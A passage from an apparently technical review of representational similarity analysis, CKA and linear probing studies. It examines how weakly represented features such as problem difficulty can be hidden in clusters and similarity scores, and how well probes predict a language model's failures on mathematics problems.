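The exact zero depends on having only one problem of each kind. With many problems of each kind, some pairs match in both topic and difficulty, and Spearman's correlation with the difficulty table rises to about 0.45. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, so even a small difference can have a large effect if it is perfectly consistent. Real distances also reflect wording, format and other features. If these add random variation with a standard deviation of 3 to each distance, the correlation with difficulty drops to about 0.09, while the correlation with topic is still about 0.85.

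### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. Its usual, linear form starts by subtracting the average embedding from every embedding. It then takes the dot product of every pair of items in each network, and compares the two resulting tables:

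CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of items i and j in the first network, Lᵢⱼ is the same in the second, and the sums run over all i and j. The result lies between 0 and 1.

CKA uses the dot products rather than their ranks, so features with large variance dominate it even more. In the four-item example, topic has 100 times the variance of difficulty in the model's representations. The model's CKA is 0.99995 with a model that encodes only topic and 0.01 with one that encodes only difficulty.

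### Networks that compute an easy and a hard feature

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that training produces such imbalances. In its simplest experiment, a network has to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature is whether one particular input is 1. The hard feature is whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1, which no weighted sum of the inputs can determine. The remaining inputs are random and irrelevant, and the two features are statistically independent.

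They used a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which each layer feeds the next, with four hidden layers. By the end of training it answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. They then looked at the last hidden layer, from which the network reads both answers in the same way, using a weighted sum. For each feature, they fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value, and calculated

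R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The easy feature therefore contributed about ten times as much to the squared distances between inputs, even though the network computed both features equally well.

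A plot of the first two principal components showed two clear clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. The hard feature separated the inputs along the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three or four easy features alongside the hard one, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth component, respectively. When all but the top two components were discarded, the original network still classified inputs perfectly by the easy feature but was at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components.

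Clustering might have found the hard feature in the simplest network. Lampinen and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. With one easy feature, the plot showed groups that differed in the hard feature. With four easy features, a viewer without the labels would have had trouble telling that the hard feature was there. A language model represents far more than four features, so the case with four easy features is probably the more relevant one.

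They also checked that the network used the directions they had found. Adding a multiple of the hard feature's direction to the activations flipped the network's answers to the hard question and left its easy answers unchanged, except at extreme strengths. Adding the easy feature's direction had the corresponding effect on the easy answers. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller multiple because the two groups of activations were closer together along the hard feature's direction.

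### What determines a feature's share of the variance

Networks usually learn simple features first, so the imbalance could result from the order of learning. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature alone until the network had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Much of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" by combining "at least one is true" with "they are not both true", or by combining "X without Y" with "Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate activations, and a regression on the final yes-or-no value misses much of that activity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the hard feature's four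 inputs. Even on this measure, the easy feature still accounted for much more variance if the network had learned both features together. If it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more.

Learning a hard feature can even strengthen a network's representation of an easy one. In the networks that learned both together, the easy feature kept explaining more variance long after the networks had learned it, and this increase was fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most.

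Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally complex ones present in 50%, although the networks computed all of them perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because common features receive more training updates and so are learned earlier. But part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount in a fraction p of inputs, the resulting variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. A rare kind of task would therefore have little influence on distances even if the network encoded it as strongly as any other.

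Lampinen and colleagues found the effect of position in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers to read a string of letters and output eight judgements about it in sequence, in an order that varied between 128 training sets. In the layer just before the output, earlier judgements generally explained more variance. In the part of the network that reads the input, output position made little difference.

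The number of possible answers also had a large effect on how much variance a feature explained. In transformers trained on simple English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Grammatical structure explained the most variance in the part of the model that processes the input sentence. The choice of layer can therefore determine which property an auditor's clusters reflect.

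Simpler features did not always explain more of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Both learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, as expected, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers. Adding two irrelevant objects to each image reversed the ResNet result. In the multilayer perceptrons, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one under moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), but only with some training algorithms and only at the end of training. So an auditor can't infer a feature's share of the variance from its complexity alone.

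These results do not directly address the difficulty of test questions. In these experiments, a "hard" feature is one that is complicated for the network to compute. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, for people or for a model, is a property of the problem that language models are not usually trained to report. It probably depends on the input in a complicated way, for example through the number of steps in a solution, so it may well explain only a small share of the variance in a model's representations. But that is an inference from toy networks, and a correlate of difficulty that is easy to compute, such as length, could explain a much larger share.

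### How weakly represented features lead to failures

The imbalance can also cause failures. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. They measured this on test data in which the two features were independent and only one predicted the label.

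In the extreme case, a classifier uses only the easy feature, while the hard feature determines the right answer in the test data. The classifier is wrong whenever the two features disagree, which is half the time. Clusters that follow the easy feature will each have an error rate of 50%, and so will groups sorted by the hard feature. The failure becomes visible only when the auditor combines the two attributes, because the error rate is 0% on inputs where they agree and 100% on inputs where they disagree. A human-defined attribute can therefore be the right one and still reveal nothing until the auditor combines it with another.

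### Why two networks can look alike when only one has a skill

Suppose model A encodes both topic and difficulty, as in the four-item example, while model B encodes only topic and model C only difficulty. The rank correlation between the distance tables of A and B is 0.87, and between A and C it is 0. A researcher using RSA might conclude that A works like B and has nothing in common with C, even though A also encodes difficulty, the only feature C encodes.

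Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. A network that computed both the easy and the hard feature scored as very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. An easy-only network was never trained to compute the hard feature and would presumably do no better than chance on it, so two networks can score as very similar even if one completely lacks a skill the other has.

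More surprisingly, networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to others trained on exactly the same features than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. A complicated feature can be computed in many ways, and each network may learn a different one, which would explain this. The comparisons used only five small networks for each combination of features. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance instead of straight-line distance, and with either ordinary or rank correlation between the tables.

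This matters to an auditor who has found one model's weaknesses and wants to know whether a second model shares them. A high RSA or CKA score means that the features with the most variance are arranged similarly in the two models, but either model could still have a skill that the other lacks. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports a related result for both brains and artificial networks, where standard similarity scores did not detect even fundamental changes in how computation is divided among a system's individual units.

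Low similarity doesn't prove that two representations encode different information, either. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. A weighted sum of their responses recovers the direction perfectly at every rotation. But for inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the dot product of the responses to neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, which varies from 0 to 0.5. At φ = 0, the responses to all four inputs are equally far apart. At φ = 45 degrees, the responses to neighbouring inputs are closer together than the responses to opposite ones. The same information can therefore produce different distance tables, and potentially different clusters.

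### Confounded items and outliers

The choice of test items can also make the results misleading. If the four-item example contained only easy algebra and hard geometry, the topic and difficulty tables would be identical. A model that encoded topic but not difficulty would then match the difficulty table perfectly.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) mathematically defined two systems, one in which similarity depends on the straight-line distance between inputs and another in which it depends on the angle between them. The two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles whose distances and angles happened to agree. For dogs and aeroplanes, whose distances and angles disagreed, the correlation was low, even though neither system had changed. Dujmović and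 colleagues found similar problems using real brain recordings, and argue that the category structure of commonly used image sets makes misleadingly high scores likely in practice.

CKA has an additional weakness. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical sets of embeddings and worked out what happens when a single point in one of them moves very far away. As the distance grows, the CKA between the two sets approaches

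(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where n is the number of points, ‖x‖ is the original distance of the moved point from the mean, and D is the effective number of directions over which the points vary. With 10,000 points, 100 effective directions and a typical moved point, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.001, although 9,999 of the points are exactly where they were. RSA with a rank correlation would barely change, because a single point is involved in only 0.02% of the pairs.

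Davari and colleagues prove that when a straight boundary separates two groups of points, moving one group away from the other can also make CKA fall sharply, even though the same boundary still separates them equally well. They cite an earlier experiment that shows the opposite error, in which removing low-variance components made linear probes much less accurate but hardly affected CKA. The second error is more worrying for an auditor because difficulty may well be encoded in a low-variance component. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, describes a benchmark that tests whether a similarity measure reacts to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignores other changes. It reports that CKA and another common measure, canonical correlation analysis, each failed one half of that test.

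The number of items also matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results, and that a version focused on near neighbours needed 30,000. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks.

### Possible remedies

Better test items solve part of the problem. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends combining natural items with controlled ones that break up the correlations between important features, and then testing on categories left out of the original analysis. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. A mathematics benchmark would therefore include easy and hard problems of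 similar length in every topic. But balancing the items doesn't make a weak feature stronger. Difficulty still has a correlation of 0 in the four-item example, which is perfectly balanced.

A researcher can also reweight the features. In the example, the model's distance is exactly 10 times the topic entry plus 1 times the difficulty entry. A regression on both tables would recover both weights and show that difficulty contributes, but like any supervised metric, it requires difficulty labels. Whitening needs no labels, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring differences in variance introduces another large bias. Their simple network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer affect its answers, and whitening would give the other 62 the same weight as those two.

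Interventions, such as pushing activations along a direction and checking whether the answers change, give stronger evidence that a network uses a feature. But researchers usually choose which directions to test using regressions, principal components or clusters, so they may never test a weak one. A strong push can also hide another mechanism that normally contributes to the same answer.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore argue for describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, and then checking which representations account for it. This is simple in their toy network, because anyone who found only the easy feature would notice that it didn't explain the network's answers to the second question. Nobody can list everything a language model does, so an auditor has to choose which behaviours to check. Sorting tests by human-defined attributes is one way to choose, and it doesn't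 require the attributes to have a large effect on distances.

Similarity analysis is still useful. The high-variance features do affect what the networks compute, and the two-feature and easy-only networks looked alike because they share a computation. But the experiments undermine the inference that the main groups in a representation reflect all the distinctions the network makes.

### Comparisons with human similarity judgements

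Researchers also use RSA to test whether models organise the world as people do. They collect people's judgements of how alike objects are, turn them into a similarity table and compare it with one from a model.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) made this comparison for VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The human and model tables had a correlation of 0.55, so they shared about 30% of their variance. Some of the model's individual dimensions matched human similarity much better than others, with correlations of up to 0.80.

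Such agreement might come from a few simple features that almost any training would produce, a possibility that Lampinen and colleagues raise for comparisons between models and brains. The VGG-16 results count against the simplest version of this idea, since it took 40 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in similarity to the human table. But *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found that very coarse training objectives were enough to produce human-aligned representations. The study compared networks with human similarity judgements, human brain scans and recordings from macaque brains. It chose the best layer of each network on one set of items and reported the correlation on another, which prevents a lucky choice of layer from inflating the score.

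These studies measure conceptual similarity, not difficulty. People will probably judge two problems about triangles to be alike even if 90% of students solve one and 10% solve the other. A model could therefore match such judgements perfectly and still produce clusters that hide its failures on the harder problems.

RSA can also use a table of human difficulty, in which each entry is the difference between two problems' solve rates. Nili and colleagues allow for behavioural tables like this, including ones based on reaction times. A low correlation with such a table would not show that the model lacks information about difficulty, as the four-item example demonstrates. A high correlation would only concern how the model represents the problems, so finding out whether people and models fail on the same items requires comparing their errors directly. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*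 (2024), which covers up to 241 models and 50 measures, lists similarity judgements and error patterns as separate kinds of evidence; only error patterns depend on whether the answers were right.

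## Probing experiments: what language models encode about difficulty

In the controlled experiments, the researchers chose which features their networks computed. Nobody knows all the features a language model computes, so an auditor first has to test whether its activations contain information about difficulty. On competition mathematics problems, linear probes can predict human difficulty very well from the activations, but they predict the model's own failures only moderately well.

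### How to train a difficulty probe

The researcher needs problems with difficulty scores and, for each problem, the model's activation vector h at every layer. Most studies take h at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, where the chat format adds fixed markers after the question. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the vectors over all the prompt's tokens.

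The probe predicts difficulty as w·h + b, with one weight for each entry of h. Because h often has thousands of entries and there may be only a few hundred problems, ordinary regression could fit the training scores perfectly and still be useless on new problems. Ridge regression counters this by penalising large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the difficulty score of problem i and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

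The probe then predicts the difficulty of problems it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the problems into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The score is usually Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. If both sets of difficulties follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.88 means the probe puts about 85% of random pairs of problems in the right order. At 0.58 it gets about 70% right, and at zero it gets half.

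Researchers often train a separate probe for every layer and token position and report the best one, which inflates the score. Ishraq and colleagues give an example from a public challenge to predict whether a model that solved a problem would still solve it after it was reworded. The organisers' baseline probe had a reported accuracy of 58.4%, but the average across layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%. The inflation matters much less when correlations are strong, because with 500 problems even the best of a thousand useless probes would reach a correlation of only about 0.15. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoid the inflation by choosing the layer, token and penalty on one set of problems and testing once on another. Their test set for the AMC competition problems had 2,975 items.

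### Human and model labels on different problems

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using three subsets of Easy2Hard-Bench. The best correlations with the difficulty scores were 0.88 for the AMC problems and 0.81 for the Codeforces programming problems, both of which have human difficulty scores. The best correlation for the GSM8K word problems, whose scores come from language models, was 0.58.

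Probes easily recovered how hard people find a problem from nearly any model's activations. The lowest AMC correlation was 0.82, for a model with half a billion parameters. A model that small probably can't solve many competition problems, so activations seem able to indicate how hard people find a problem even if the model can't solve it.

Larger models did somewhat better. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the formula

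1 − ρ = C × N^(−a)

where ρ is the probe's correlation, N is the number of parameters, and C and a are constants. The exponent a was 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model ten times larger would therefore close about 14%, 10% and 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation, respectively. The fit was loose, particularly for GSM8K, where model size explained only 12% of the variation.

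They also studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, training new probes after every step. The model's accuracy on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half of their correlation in the early and middle layers. After they removed the overall trend across training, checkpoints with stronger AMC probes tended to be more accurate, and those with stronger GSM8K probes tended to be slightly less accurate. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that human labels capture a stable signal that training amplifies, whereas labels derived from models become misaligned as models improve.

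The comparison can't support that conclusion by itself, because the two kinds of label belong to different problems. GSM8K contains only school word problems, which probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the probe's errors are no larger. The GSM8K scores also come from the results of models on a public leaderboard, so the probe had to predict difficulty for other models rather than for the probed model. The link between probe strength and accuracy comes from one training run. Successive checkpoints in that run are almost the same model, so the link is weaker evidence than the number of checkpoints suggests.

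### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

The later study by Lugoloobi and colleagues removes the main confound by testing both human difficulty and the probed model's success rate on the AMC problems. The table shows how well each label correlates with the predictions of a linear probe and of a text baseline that uses only the problem's word frequencies.

| Label and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
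|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model success, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is still easier to predict than a model's success rate, so the earlier contrast was not due only to using different problems. Noisy labels don't explain it either, at least for the two Qwen models, whose success rates come from 50 attempts per problem. The reason may be that a human difficulty score averages over very many students, which cancels out their individual quirks, while a success rate describes a single model. A single student's results would presumably also be harder to predict than the average.

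Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network rarely helped. When predicting GPT-OSS-20B's success rate at high reasoning, the network scored 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. The model's representations may therefore not contain the missing information in any accessible form, although the 640 training problems may also have been too few for a more flexible probe.

The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 as GPT-OSS-20B reasons longer needs some care, because a better model leaves less variation to predict. With only five attempts per problem, many problems at high reasoning have five correct answers and tie as the easiest. No ranking without ties can then reach a correlation of 1. If the label were simply pass or fail, the highest possible Spearman correlation would be

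√(3p(1 − p))

where p is the share of problems that the model solves. GPT-OSS-20B solved 60.3% of the AMC problems at low reasoning and 83.7% at high reasoning, judged by the most common of its five answers. These shares give ceilings of 0.85 and 0.64. The real labels have six possible values, so the actual ceilings are higher, but ties could still account for a good part of the fall. They can't account for all of it. The AUC, which doesn't drop merely because a model solves more problems, also fell, from 0.79 to 0.69.

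Despite its lower correlation, the probe for model success was better than the human difficulty score at separating the problems GPT-OSS-20B got wrong from those it got right, at all three reasoning levels. The probe had the advantage of being trained on the model's own results, which the human score doesn't use. But auditors can usually collect such results, so the comparison fairly reflects the choice they face in practice.

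The 0.88 correlation in the first study therefore shows that human difficulty is easy to recover from the activations, not that it predicts where the model fails. An auditor who used the most accurate probe would closely reproduce the human score, which is the weaker predictor of that model's errors. The second study also weakens the claim that model-derived labels become misaligned. Scores from a fixed group of leaderboard models may well become outdated as a model improves, but the auditor can remeasure the model's own success rate.

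Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including many that it solved reliably. This pattern was stronger at higher reasoning levels. The length of a model's reasoning on a problem is therefore a poor measure of how often the model fails at it.

### High-dimensional directions and low-dimensional plots

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct contrast between what a probe recovers and what a plot shows. They trained probes on final-layer activations for problems from the DeepMath collection, whose difficulty levels, from 3 to 9, they describe as human annotations. The probes' predictions correlated with these levels at 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers' low-dimensional plots did not clearly separate the levels, although the harder problems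 gathered together somewhat in the plot for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

This matches the worked example, but the plots are only suggestive. They show only a few of the activations' dimensions, and an auditor would normally cluster using many more.

Ishraq and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty signal lies in the most variable directions. They scored the difficulty of each of 497 olympiad problems as the logarithm of the number of tokens that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, generated for it. Probes on four different models predicted this score with correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. Ishraq and colleagues then restricted the probes to the top principal components of each layer.

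| Principal components kept in each layer | Correlation with reasoning length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| All dimensions | 0.77 to 0.79 |

No single component holds the whole signal, which fits with the overlapping levels in the plots. But PCA preserves difficulty better here than in the worked example, where it would discard difficulty first. Here, 20 components out of thousands of dimensions retain almost all of the signal, and even the most variable component correlates moderately with difficulty. Clusters of these activations would probably differ somewhat in average reasoning length.

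Probes might predict difficulty from a problem's topic or format. Ishraq and colleagues found that phrases such as "irreducible fraction" were associated with longer predicted reasoning, and "compute" and "what is" with shorter predicted reasoning. K-means could easily group problems by the kind of answer they ask for and leave hard and easy problems mixed within each group.

### Early and late layers in 21 languages

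The layer matters as well as the direction. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate the AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. Using four models, they trained a probe in each language and tested it on unseen problems in that language and in all the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes tested in the language they were trained on did best around layer 30, with an average correlation of 0.82. Probes tested in another language did best around layer 16, with an average of 0.78. Using the later layer lowered the correlation in other languages by 0.177, while using the earlier layer lowered the correlation in the training language by only 0.014.

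Civelli and colleagues interpret this as two stages, with an early representation of difficulty shared across languages and a later one specific to each language. The transfer peak came before the same-language peak in all four models, but the same-language peak was not always in the late layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the transfer peak was around layer 9 and the same-language peak around layer 14, both in the first half. The later layer's advantage within a language is also small enough that choosing the best layer and the penalty on the test problems could account for some of it.

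Because the probe transfers between languages, it can't merely have learned a list of English words typical of hard problems. It could still be detecting topic, though. A translated problem keeps its subject, numbers and formulas, so a probe that rated combinatorics as harder than arithmetic would work in any language the model understands. For an auditor with tests in several languages, a middle layer seems the safer choice, because in the later layers of the Llama models, at least, a direction that indicates difficulty in one language works less well in another.

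### What the wording alone predicts

The text baseline in the earlier table, TF-IDF, counts the words in each problem, gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the collection, and fits a ridge regression to the result. It uses no language model, yet it reached 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty. At 0.72, it would order about 76% of random pairs of problems correctly, compared with 84% for the best probe. Problem length predicted very little (0.15), so the baseline's predictions depend mostly on which words appear.

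The probe's score therefore overstates what the activations add. They improve the correlation over word frequencies by 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success. So although activations predict human difficulty better overall, they improve more on word frequencies when predicting the model's own success.

Other controls remove even more of the signal. Lee and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between their probe's predictions and difficulty, controlling for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first output token (entropy). It was 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, down from 0.85, and it was 0.43 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for Llama. They applied the three controls together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Entropy is also a questionable control, because a model may well be uncertain when a problem is hard, so controlling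 for it may remove some real information about difficulty. Even so, for Qwen the probe's apparent accuracy depends almost entirely on properties that an auditor could measure without a probe.

Studies that predict correctness without difficulty scores find similarly modest gains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most 3 percentage points over the best baseline that used the prompt or the question's category. The same activations helped more in distinguishing refusals from invented answers, with a gain of 7.4 points over word frequencies. The paper explains that refusing is the model's own decision, which its activations have to encode, while correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*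 (2026) finds that hidden states alone (AUC 0.683) predicted correctness about as well as the model's output probabilities combined with six features of the question (0.681), though using everything together added about 0.05.

Such a baseline can include human labels. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used the human difficulty level, the topic, five statistics of the text and the identity of the model to predict whether two small models would eventually solve MATH problems, with an AUC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised the AUC to 0.85, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with only 17 test problems.

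Bulut also explains why many probes seem to track a model's progress when they only identify hard problems. If the test data pool many problems, a probe can score well by giving every attempt at a hard problem a low score. He rebuilt a published probe that reads the first few tokens of an answer and got an AUC of 0.849 on pooled data. When he compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUC was 0.496, which is chance. A probe that reads the prompt before the model answers can't distinguish attempts at the same problem, because the activations are the same each time. An auditor who wants to know which kinds of task a model fails doesn't need to distinguish them, but the probe then has to predict failure better than other descriptions of the task do.

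Word frequencies can also predict a human-defined attribute better than embeddings from a separate model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses the six levels of cognitive demand in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions. A classifier trained on word frequencies identified the level with 73% accuracy, while one trained on sentence embeddings reached 62% (chance is about 17%). An auditor who clusters sentence embeddings may therefore have less information about a human-defined attribute than simple word counts would provide.

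### Control tasks and residuals

A control task checks whether a probe succeeds only because it is flexible enough to fit any labels. The researcher retrains the probe on the same inputs with random labels. If it does nearly as well, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about what the representation encodes. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) includes a version of this control that shuffles the difficulty scores among the items before training.

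Shuffling the difficulty scores is a rather weak test when every problem appears only once, because a probe can't predict random scores for problems it hasn't seen. The test mainly reveals leaks between training and test data, or results inflated by picking the best of many layers. It can't show whether the probe relies on topic or length, because shuffling also destroys their relationship to difficulty.

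That study therefore adds two stricter checks. It holds out every item from one planning task at a time, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the task, and it removes the part of the activations that measurable features of the planning problem can predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies the second kind of check to prompt length. It fits a regression from length to each of the 2,560 activation dimensions and trains a second probe on the residuals. Because the regression is linear, that probe could still use a nonlinear relationship between length and the activations.

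### Transfer to new data

A probe that has learned the vocabulary or topics of one collection of problems should do worse on another. Lee and colleagues tested this by applying their DeepMath probes to MATH500 without retraining. The correlation between the probes' predictions and MATH500's five difficulty levels was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the DeepSeek model, roughly half the original values or less. The average prediction still rose from each level to the next in all three models, so the probes capture something general about difficulty, but they aren't accurate enough to sort individual problems well.

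Transfer also depends on the kind of task. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, averaged a model's activations over trivia questions it answered correctly and over those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for predicting success. For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the same questions from a separate text embedder. The linear classifier on these embeddings did slightly better on new trivia questions, but the direction did better on other factual questions, by 5 to 18 AUC points for which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 for the birth years of notable people. Neither method predicted success well on the math problems in GSM8K.

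These probing results are some of the clearest evidence that a model's activations contain information about its failures that isn't in the meaning of the text. But knowing a fact and carrying out a calculation seem to involve different signals, so an auditor can't assume that one direction marks failure on every kind of task.

Transfer within mathematics varied by model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems and got an AUC of 0.72 on GSM8K, compared with 0.77 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, the corresponding figures were 0.52 and 0.64. This model's MATH-trained probe worked reasonably well on MATH (0.74) but did barely better than chance on GSM8K, whose problems are easier.

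### Whether models use the difficulty direction

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain information about difficulty. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers steer the model by pushing its activations along a difficulty direction, as Lampinen and colleagues did with the features of their toy networks. Steering experiments on difficulty have produced conflicting results.

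Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500. Pushing towards "easy" raised accuracy at every difficulty level, shortened the answers and made the model write more Python code. Pushing towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. However, in one of their examples the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the length limit, and pushing towards "easy" stops the repetition. The benefit could come from preventing such breakdowns, which may have nothing to do with difficulty. They didn't compare these results with pushing along a random direction, and they tested only one model.

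Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found something close to the opposite in models trained to reason at length. They computed an easy-to-hard vector by subtracting the average activation for the easiest MATH problems from the average for harder ones. Subtracting this vector during generation shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding it lengthened the reasoning and, in moderation, improved accuracy slightly. For example, it raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 92.2% to 92.7% on MATH500 and from 50.4% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

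Ishraq and colleagues then found no effect on reasoning length in a preregistered test. They shifted Qwen3.5-4B's activations at layer 15 by two standard deviations both ways along their probe's direction. The probe's readings in later layers moved as intended, by about 0.19 on the logarithmic scale each way. If reasoning length had followed the readings, its logarithm would have differed by 0.26 to 0.37 between the two shifts. The measured difference was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.099 to 0.111.

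These experiments differ in model, layer, steering strength and how they choose the direction. A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, such as topic and length, so steering along it may change several things at once. A ridge probe is trained to predict difficulty, and its weights can point in a direction along which the activations hardly vary and which may have no effect on later layers. Ishraq and colleagues tested only one such direction, at one strength, although their results suggest that the difficulty signal occupies 20 to 50 dimensions.

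Steering results are easier to interpret when compared with the effects of steering along other directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies correctness instead of difficulty, reports that steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. The effect was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 points for a direction perpendicular to the learned one. Neither of these was distinguishable from zero.

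Lee and colleagues ran a comparable check on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They looked for heads in the final layer whose output raised the probe's prediction for hard problems or lowered it for easy ones. Strengthening the "hard" heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and weakening the "easy" ones raised the predicted difficulty of level 3 problems by about 41%. This is hardly surprising, because they had used the same probe to select the heads.

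A later version of the paper measured the effect with a new probe trained on separate data. It also changed random heads and "norm-matched" heads, whose activations were similar in size to those of the selected heads.

| Intended change | Heads changed | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower predicted difficulty | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Lower predicted difficulty | Norm-matched | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
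| Lower predicted difficulty | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Raise predicted difficulty | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Raise predicted difficulty | Norm-matched | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Raise predicted difficulty | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

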